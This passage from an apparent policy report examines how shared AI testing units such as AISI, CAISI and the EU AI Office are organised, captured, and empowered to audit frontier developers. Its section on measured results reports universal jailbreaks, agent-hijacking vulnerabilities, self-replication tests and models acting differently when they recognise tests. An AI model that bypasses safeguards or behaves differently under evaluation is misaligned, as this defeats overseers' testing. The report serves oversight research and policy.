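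CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also lost people when it dismissed 73 probationary employees in early 2025. Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits or people new to their posts, so such a cut is particularly dangerous for a new AI unit, where nearly all the staff may be recent recruits. CAISI survived, but it has since had the rapid changes of director and the moves to the White House described earlier.

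In the earlier illustration, eight regulators needed either a central pool of 11 experts or a pool of five plus one expert each. The second option means paying two more salaries, but it also gives the regulators some protection against a change of government. If a new government closed the pool of five, they would still have eight people who knew their sectors and had used the shared tests, whereas closing the pool of 11 would leave them with none of the experts.

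Tools can outlast the team that made them if others already have copies. 18F published much of its code and many of its guides, so people could keep using them after it closed. A shared testing team could also publish its software, and give each regulator a copy of any test questions that must stay secret from firms.

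## How independent are shared units, and who acts on their findings?

The US government's purchasing agency could close 18F because it employed the unit's staff and controlled its budget. At other shared units, ministers may appoint the head and can cut the budget. The firms a unit examines hold the information it needs and may later hire its staff. If several regulators pay for the unit, none of them will welcome a finding that they overlooked a fault. A unit that is well protected from pressure by one of these groups can still be exposed to pressure from another.

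### Four bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints its head | Who controls its budget | Freedom to publish | Power to choose cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCF | Chief executives of the four members | The members, unanimously | Depends on the members | Has no cases; members agree on projects |
| AP | Dutch government, by royal decree | Dutch government and parliament | Publishes its own reports, including critical ones | Free as data protection authority; none as coordinator |
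| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission, within the EU budget | Publishes as part of the Commission | Commission decides, within its powers under the AI Act |
| AISI | UK government | Its parent department | No guarantee in law | Chooses within a remit set by ministers, if it can get access |

Ministers have no direct control over the DRCF, but they have some over its members. The head of the ICO was a Crown appointee, accountable to Parliament. When John Edwards resigned in June 2026 after a workplace investigation, he submitted his resignation to the science department (ICO, 2026). In January 2025, ministers who wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The members constrain the forum more than ministers do. Each can veto the workplan, so the DRCF is unlikely to investigate whether one of them has supervised AI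 badly.

EU data protection law forbids the AP to take instructions from anyone and requires the Dutch state to give it its own staff and budget. The AP needs this protection because the government is one of the main users of the algorithms it examines. In July 2026, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom's *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) urged the AP's new chair, Geert Potjewijd, to put more effort into enforcement. The two groups complained that public bodies still used risk profiling in policing, social security and migration despite its discriminatory effects. The legal protection is less clear for the AP's coordinating work, which ministers fund separately and which also covers algorithms that use no personal data.

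The EU AI Office has real powers but little independence, since it is part of the Commission. The Commission wants to attract AI investment and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The Commission could therefore have reasons to delay a case that are unrelated to the test results.

AISI is the closest of the four to ministers. In February 2025 the technology secretary told Parliament that AISI works on risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Until September 2026 Jade Leung both worked at AISI and advised the prime minister, which helped AISI's findings reach the top of government quickly but made it harder for outsiders to tell scientific advice from political advice. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media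 reports of an earlier plan to turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The government has since moved it into the Cabinet Office instead.

In practice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a good deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of test results, and in November 2026 its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). But no law protects its freedom to publish, and Parliament has had trouble reaching the institute. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

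### How capture happens in a technical unit

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* distinguishes material capture, which includes the hope of a job in industry, from capture through information and culture. All three can affect a team that only runs tests.

An AISI researcher at the top of the pay scale could earn at least £105,000 a year more at Anthropic. Test results are often ambiguous, so the researcher could please a future employer without falsifying anything, by accepting the developer's explanation of an odd result or spending the last week of a project on something else.

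A unit can also depend too much on what a firm chooses to show it. Suppose the savings firm gives the testers 10,000 conversation logs, all from the month after it fixed a fault in its pension advice. If the fix cut the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, the testers will find about 20 errors instead of the 200 or so they would have found in logs from an earlier month. Even if they test flawlessly, the firm has in effect chosen the result. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the months itself. Von Knebel gives a much more serious example from aviation, where the American regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work and missed critical faults in the 737 MAX.

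Cultural capture is harder to spot because nobody has to gain from it. People who trained in the same laboratories tend to agree about which risks are interesting and which tests are good. In 2024 a House of Lords committee wanted stronger safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" in the science department and regulators, according to International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Von Knebel writes that an EU expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed its proposed "red lines", such as those on autonomous weapons, in favour of what industry representatives called a positive vision.

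The AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired many people from AI companies and concentrates on risks that those companies also talk about. That is weak evidence of capture, because ministers chose the remit and the risks may well be the most serious ones. AISI's formal partnerships raise a more specific concern. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* had argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

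If AISI were completely insulated from developers, it would lose access to unreleased models, which it can get only by agreement. But an agreement to test a model is different from a joint research project whose success both sides want to announce. AISI could assign separate staff to the two and publish the terms of both.

### What studies of the revolving door find

The revolving door is the movement of people between regulators and the industries they oversee. The evidence on whether it weakens enforcement is mixed.

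*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (Ed deHaan and three colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, the lawyers who later left for private practice had enforced the law more aggressively, judged by measures such as how much money they recovered and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. Their results should have been weaker if lawyers went easy on firms to win favour with future employers, but winning hard cases shows law firms a skill worth paying for.

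In a 2018 working paper, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among American patent examiners, who are technical specialists and so perhaps closer to AI testers. They reported that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Von Knebel also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office.

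One possible explanation is that other people can see how hard a lawyer fights a case, but hardly anyone checks whether an examiner should have refused a particular patent. AI testing involves both visible and unchecked work. Publishing a test that others can repeat gives its designer a reputation for rigour, while a private decision not to look into something doesn't affect anyone's reputation. If this explanation is right, publishing methods and recording why the team dropped a line of inquiry may do more good than trying to keep out people who want to work in industry later.

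In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a 2017 study of American medical research funding, Danielle Li found that reviewers were biased in favour of projects in their own area but also better at judging their quality. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Grant review differs from enforcement, but a shared team faces a similar choice when deciding whether to assign a former Google DeepMind engineer to a Google DeepMind model. The engineer may be too sympathetic, but may also be the only person who knows which training records to ask for. Pairing the engineer with a sceptical colleague from elsewhere would keep most of that knowledge.

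### Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest safeguard, but it can make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they secretly earned more for high estimates, and about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for the increase. Disclosure may work better for a regulator, which can get a second test, than for a volunteer who has nobody else to ask.

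Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in certain decisions. It suits a large organisation with many unrelated cases. But in a unit that tests models from five developers, a finding about one company can help its competitors, so someone with a stake in one developer would have to recuse themselves from nearly every decision.

A cooling-off period bars people from some or all industry work for a time after they leave their job. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz and two colleagues studied an American rule of this kind, which applies only to federal employees paid above a threshold. They found unusually many salaries just below that threshold. In the agencies where the effect was strongest, about a third of regulators appeared to give up roughly 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. Von Knebel warns that such limits can also deter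 good candidates from applying.

A shared team could pay departing testers to wait before working for a developer, but this is expensive when terms are short. In the earlier illustration, a team of 12 whose members stay two years loses six people a year. Paying each of them £40,000 for a six-month wait would cost £240,000 a year, as much as three more testers at £80,000 each. A narrower rule would let former testers work for a developer straight away but bar them from using confidential information or dealing with their old team.

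Britain relies largely on published advice to oversee the jobs former ministers take. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vetted such jobs noted that Sunak had made numerous decisions as prime minister that affected AI companies. Problems can take a long time to come out. Grant Shapps, another former minister, joined an aerospace company in November 2024, but *Correspondence Grant Shapps Chair Cambridge Aerospace* concluded that he had "allowed a perception of impropriety to develop" only after he resigned in April 2026.

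### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

A dispute in September 2026 showed how the British government handles a conflict of interest while the person involved is still in office. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses public money to fund high-risk scientific research. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order it to change a model. Matt Clifford had been its first chair since July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

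On 2 September Anthropic announced that Clifford would become its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Clifford planned to keep the ARIA post. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said the two roles would not conflict.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that the plan created "a clear conflict of interest". In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had safeguarded confidence in ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made before agreeing to the arrangement, what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

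Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and said the Anthropic job should not distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the Guardian instead described Clifford as forced out under pressure from senior MPs.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September. Officials had known about the job since 31 July. They had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members and in August agreed measures with the department's most senior official. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and ARIA information was not to be used to Anthropic's advantage.

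Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November under further conditions. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford could not use the position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts.

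The reply answers the first three questions in outline but omits the assessment itself, and it does not answer the fourth. Most of the safeguards also relied on Clifford to recognise a conflict and recuse himself. The ban on partnerships was stronger because ARIA could comply with it whatever Clifford did.

Neither letter claims that Anthropic gained anything improperly. The case is useful mainly because officials had five weeks to consider the conflict privately and thought recusal would be enough, yet the arrangement ended less than a week after it became public. Recusal would be harder to rely on in a shared testing unit. ARIA can fund neurotechnology without affecting Anthropic, but almost any week's work at an institute that tests leading AI models would affect the company.

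### Passing the evidence on

Suppose a shared team finds that the savings chatbot tells some customers to move their pensions into unsuitable products. The FCA can act on this only if the evidence passes lawfully from the firm to the testers and back.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to disclose without the necessary consent confidential information that the FCA has received about a firm. Treasury regulations allow disclosure for certain public functions. The same duty of secrecy binds experts whom the FCA instructs, so the FCA can hire the shared team for its case and give it the conversation logs. A summary that does not identify any firm is easier to share because the Act does not treat it as confidential.

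Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can disclose information about a business to help with its own functions or with specified functions of other bodies. It must first consider whether it can leave out material whose disclosure would seriously harm the business's legitimate interests. AISI has no statutory functions, so the CMA would probably have to bring it in to help with a CMA case in order to share information with it. AISI could not then reuse the evidence in an ICO case unless the CMA agreed and the law allowed it.

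If each regulator's data has to stay within its own case, a team serving four regulators may have to run the same test four times, which reduces the savings from sharing. Before requesting any data, a regulator should therefore check which information-sharing gateways cover the other bodies that may need the result.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. This protects companies and the people in the data, but it makes it harder to follow the advice to keep a test so that someone can rerun it. For example, a team that kept its code but deleted the patient scans would need new scans for the next version of the software. Article 78 still allows EU authorities to exchange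 information and warn one another, but they need a confidentiality arrangement to share confidential findings with a regulator outside the EU, such as Britain's MHRA.

Secrecy can also prevent anyone from checking a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The published report had redactions, and a Commons committee asked for the full version. In a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf, saying the missing material could help competitors, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title that a risk from publication was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for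 one by 11 December. A regulator with legal powers to demand the document would not need the company's consent.

### Who answers if the test is wrong

A British regulator may rely on another body's test as evidence, but it has to make the decision itself. In 1970 the High Court overturned a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel on farmland, because the minister had in effect left the decision to the agriculture minister. If the FCA automatically fined every firm whose chatbot failed an AISI test, a court could overturn the fines for the same reason. The FCA should ask what the test measured, whether the firm's customers use the version tested, and how often the test is wrong.

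The FCA must also normally show the firm the evidence it relied on, and any other material that might undermine the FCA's case. It can withhold some material, for instance to protect another company's commercial interests. If the evidence includes secrets about the underlying model, the savings firm may want to see them and the developer may object. Test questions that AISI wants to keep out of future training data raise a similar problem.

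If the firm disputes the FCA's decision, it can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which can consider new evidence. The firm could hire its own expert to rerun the test, and the shared team's engineer might have to explain the method under cross-examination. If the CMA finds that a company broke competition law, the company can also challenge the facts before the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In both cases the regulator has to defend its decision, even if another body made the mistake. The shared unit should therefore agree in advance to keep its records and supply a witness.

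Getting compensation is harder. The FCA is largely immune from claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. AISI is a directorate, so a firm would have to sue the government and persuade a court that AISI owed it a duty of care. A firm could lose many customers over a wrong result before the tribunal corrects it, which is a good reason to let the firm comment on the test before anyone publishes the result.

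### Should testers and enforcers be separate?

Firms have reason to be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. In American aviation, pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes directly to the regulator, which could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the regulator. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the pilot reports it promptly.

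AISI has benefited from a similar separation. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding overview, describes plans for it to inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation. When a member of the House of Lords asked about giving it binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Developers have let AISI test unreleased models, presumably in part because it cannot block their release.

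But anonymity works less well for AI developers than for pilots. There are thousands of pilots and only a few leading developers, so a detailed finding will often identify the company even without its name. Separation also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a bad result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute also found AISI's testing disconnected from regulatory action and called for a regulator with its own powers. The campaign group ControlAI would go further and turn AISI into an independent regulator.

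Merging the two jobs would make it clear who has to act, but every request for information would look like the start of a case, and firms would respond through their lawyers. A single body can reduce this problem by separating the jobs internally. The FCA already has to do something similar when it disciplines a firm, since at least one decision-maker must not have been directly involved in establishing the evidence.

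Another option is to give the testers no powers but require somebody else to respond to their findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot order changes. However, the transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation it makes to the department, and give reasons for any refusal. The EU's scientific panel has a weaker version. It can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model, and the Commission may then use its powers but does not have to.

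Requiring regulators to reply to a shared unit's findings would suit the unit better than a merger, provided that firms know in advance which findings it must pass on. The unit might tell only the firm about a 4% error rate on tax questions while there is time to fix it, but have to report at once that a chatbot reveals one customer's bank transactions to another. Firms would probably be a little less candid about the most serious faults, but it is worth accepting that to have a regulator look at them. The FCA or the ICO would have to reply to findings about the savings chatbot. If the fault lay in the underlying model, however, the unit might have no British regulator to send its finding to.

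## Can a shared unit audit a frontier model?

No existing shared unit can fully audit a frontier model. AISI has skilled testers but no legal powers. The EU AI Office has legal powers but far fewer testers than AISI.

### Testing a model and auditing its developer

To test a model's abilities before release, testers need access to the model and a good set of tasks. They can do most of the work from outside by sending the model instructions and grading its responses.

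Much of the evidence needed to audit a developer comes from outside the model. Suppose a developer promises to keep its unreleased models off the internet during training. An auditor would first turn the promise into something checkable, such as no connections from the training computers to any outside address. The auditor would then pick several weeks, demand the network records for them, and compare those records with the company's own list of incidents. Next, the auditor would interview the engineers who can change the network settings and try to make a forbidden connection from inside. If the records showed one four-minute connection, the auditor would need a written requirement to decide whether it was a breach.

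Questioning the finished model would probably never reveal that connection. It also would not show how the company's staff use a model before release or which warnings managers overruled. Outside testers may never get access to some models because the company keeps them for internal work, including building the next model.

Auditing a model's safeguards requires both outside testing and company records. Outside testers can try to get round the model's filters, but auditors need the records to confirm that customers will get the same filters as the testers did.

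| | Testing abilities before release | Auditing the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, ideally with a version that has its safeguards switched off | Also training records, logs of internal use, safeguard designs, incident reports and staff |
| Staff | Engineers and specialists in each risk, such as cyberattacks or biology | Also investigators, security auditors and lawyers |
| Computing power | Enough for thousands of runs | Similar, plus secure facilities for examining the model's internals |
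| Time | Weeks before each release | Probably months for a first audit, then regular checks |
| Legal authority | An agreement can be enough | Power to demand evidence and penalise refusal |
| Standard | Useful but not essential | Essential |

The bodies in this comparison each have some of these things.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | DRCF | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Powers mainly cover models on the EU market | No | No |
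| Developers' records | What developers offer | What developers offer | Can demand them | No; members can in their own fields | Can demand them where personal data is involved |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very few | 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026, plus outside experts | Core team of about 20, with no pool of testers | No known frontier team |
| Computing power | Large | Limited by a $10 million budget | Can hire outside evaluators | None of its own | None known for this work |
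| Control over time | Developer sets the release date | Developer sets the release date | Can set deadlines for answers | None | Can set deadlines in data protection cases |
| Power to compel | None | None | Yes, with fines | None | Only under data protection law |
| Standard | None in law | Voluntary standards | AI Act | None for frontier models | Data protection law |

The DRCF and the AP could still contribute to an audit. If a developer trained a model on people's medical records, the AP or the ICO could investigate that under data protection law. But neither could use those powers to find out whether the model helps people make weapons.

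### What the institutes have measured

AISI is good at tracking how abilities change from one model to the next, because it can give them all the same tasks. Its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the best success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

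AISI also tested safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's refusals across a range of harmful questions. The testers found one in every system they examined, but the effort required varied widely. One model's safeguards against biological misuse took ten minutes of expert time to defeat, and those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours. The developer made real progress, but a determined attacker may well be willing to spend seven hours.

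Developers sometimes give the institutes far more than they give customers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take over the computers the agent had access to in that session. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. It also gave AISI non-public details of its safeguards against biological misuse, and AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. This account comes from OpenAI and reflects well on everyone involved, but a company has little reason to invent vulnerabilities in its own product.

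Anyone can test a publicly downloadable model without permission. In the same month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in spring 2026 went further on cyberattacks than any of these. Its autumn evaluations are harder to assess. On 12 October the government announced that AISI was rigorously evaluating the latest generation of models (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but the minister gave no results. The work began only after a dispute over access.

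This evidence is about models and their safeguards, and doesn't amount to an audit of how a developer trains its models, what its staff do with them before release, or whether it reports every incident.

### How many runs are enough?

Tests of frontier models often have few runs, because a single run of a long task can take hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The range excludes rates that would make a result this high or this low very unlikely. Three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 6.7%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65.2%.

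A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten attempts. It may well have been better, but ten attempts per version on this task alone are too few to establish that. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 37% of the time.

Ten attempts are often enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since one success settles that. Showing that it almost never does something dangerous takes many more. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible:

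p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer that reports no failures in 100 runs has not ruled out a failure rate near 3%. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit on the failure rate below one in 1,000. If one run fails, the testers need about 4,740 runs in all to support the same claim. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

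Suppose each run of a long task takes four hours and costs £50 in computing. With 100 copies running at once, 3,000 runs would take five days and cost £150,000. AISI could afford that for a few of the most important tests, but hardly for every risk in every new version.

The runs also have to differ enough from one another. If testers write 30 scenarios and repeat each one 100 times, they have 3,000 runs, but some faults appear every time in one situation and never in another. For those faults, the test counts as only 30 trials, and even if all 30 are clean, the model could still fail in nearly 10% of the situations it might meet. An attacker would look for those situations, so an average failure rate can make a model seem safer than it is.

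Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a very large clean sample may not predict what they do in ordinary use.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI had trouble getting models almost from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report which found that some developers had not given the new institute their models to test before release, although they had agreed to do so at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developers that refused.

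The 2026 dispute had a different cause. In September Anthropic announced a model called Mythos 5.1 and offered it only to a group of American organisations, not to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

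Two days later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from getting early access to Mythos Preview in April.

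Anthropic appeared to comply. In its Mythos 5.1 announcement, it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as fast as possible. It declined to comment to Politico. Whether OpenAI complied is less clear, because it declined to comment to Bloomberg and it is unclear from press reports which models, if any, it held back. A British official confirmed Politico's account, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

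On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, called this a softer stance on international safety work. It came two days after President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The British government announced AISI's new evaluations the next day and credited its work with the developers and the US government.

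Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It must have been longer for Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had withheld that model before Politico's story. The timing mattered more than the number of days, because Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on the market, so any test that AISI began after the reversal came too late to influence their release. During the interruption, AISI could have tested the public versions as a customer, but without the extra access that made its earlier work on safeguards possible.

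### The EU's powers over developers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, along with any further information the Commission needs to check their compliance. The AI Office can talk with the developer before the Commission sends a request. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

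Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this if the documents don't establish whether the developer complies, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for instance after an alert from the panel. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

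A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Another article lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act also gives the AI Office a standard to judge developers against, which AISI lacks. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office is therefore the only body in the table with the legal power to conduct something close to a full audit of a frontier developer.

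It is still unknown whether a shared unit can audit a frontier model in practice. The Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act have applied only since 2 August 2026, and there seems to be no public record of a formal evaluation under Article 92. The Commission may have done more than this record shows, because confidential requests for documents would not be made public. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it.

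The procedure could also be too slow. If the AI Office spent two months on documents and three on an evaluation, it would wait five months for a result, slightly longer than the doubling time AISI estimated in February for models' cyber skills. The finding might then describe a model that most customers had already stopped using.

### A British clause and a Commons report

Britain may soon have some powers of its own. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

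Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. If an energy company uses an AI model, Smith argues, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers, wherever the developer is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and punish it for refusing. Smith, a critic of the clause, objects that ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for scrutiny.

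These accounts are compatible, since a clause can give ministers wide powers that they say they want for a narrow purpose. But even on Smith's reading, the powers would be based on the security of essential services. They would suit an inquiry into whether a model could help attackers shut down a hospital's computers. It is much less clear that they would cover a model's knowledge of biology, or a developer's use of an unreleased model at its own offices. The government also wanted to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes allies, which include the United States. That would allow sharing findings with the EU AI Office and CAISI, but not with Japan's institute.

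The bill was still before Parliament when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The committee had first taken evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how members put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and government officials.

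The report identifies ten gaps in British law and policy. One is the lack of statutory powers to obtain models. Such powers would address the problem AISI had in September. Most of the other gaps concern developers' conduct and would remain even if AISI could test every model early. They include the absence of independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and a power to stop a release. The committee also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and definitions of which risks are acceptable, without which an auditor would have no standard to audit against.

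The committee describes AISI as "not a regulator" and wants to protect the voluntary cooperation its work relies on, which is an argument for giving the new powers to a separate regulator. Parliament's human rights committee had already called for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). But a law creating such a body would not be easy to enforce, because American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction build most of the leading models, as the business committee acknowledges.

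### AISI's letter and the government's reply

On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They said there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people. But they believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

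The letter strengthens the case for audits of developers. If the most important changes happen while a company uses one model to build another, testing the finished product comes late. An auditor would want to know how much of the work the model did, who checked it, and what the company would do if it no longer understood the results.

Burnham, the prime minister, read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and published it the same day. According to Byrne's (2026) transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and using AI for good. For verification, independent experts would check whether developers manage risks effectively, and might work inside the laboratories. Burnham said some people at the companies had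 themselves called for intervention.

Experts based inside a laboratory could see how its staff use unreleased models, which outside testers rarely can. They would also be more exposed to cultural capture, so it would help to rotate them and have them report to someone outside. The proposal leaves open who would employ them and whether a company could remove them.

The government's offer is voluntary for now. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham is also offering its expertise to other countries. The Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement does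 not give AISI's share. Staff capacity may be a harder problem than money, since AISI's technical staff now have to help developers, foreign governments and standard-setters.

### Should developers be able to refuse?

Supporters of voluntary access can cite OpenAI, which showed AISI details of its safeguards that few outsiders see and within a day repaired the faults CAISI found. A company that faces a legal demand will usually send only what the demand lists, and its engineers will be less inclined to suggest other places for the testers to look. Voluntary access also lets AISI learn how the newest models work, which helps it ask better questions.

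A developer that can refuse testing controls what the public learns. Suppose ten models are due for release and three have a serious fault. Their developers submit the seven sound models and only one of the faulty ones. Even testers who made no mistakes would find a fault in one of the eight models they tested, or 12.5%, although 30% of the ten models are faulty. The two unsubmitted models would do the most harm. Testers could guard against this by publishing a list of the models they requested but did not receive, which is roughly what MPs wanted in 2024.

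The White House, not the developers, started the autumn dispute, so it is imperfect evidence that Britain needs a power to compel access, though it is often treated as proof. If Britain had used such a power, an American company would have faced a legal demand from London and a request from its own government, and would probably have given the request more weight. A British law would still have given the companies a formal reason to keep sharing, and it could have made a completed test a condition of supplying British hospitals or power stations.

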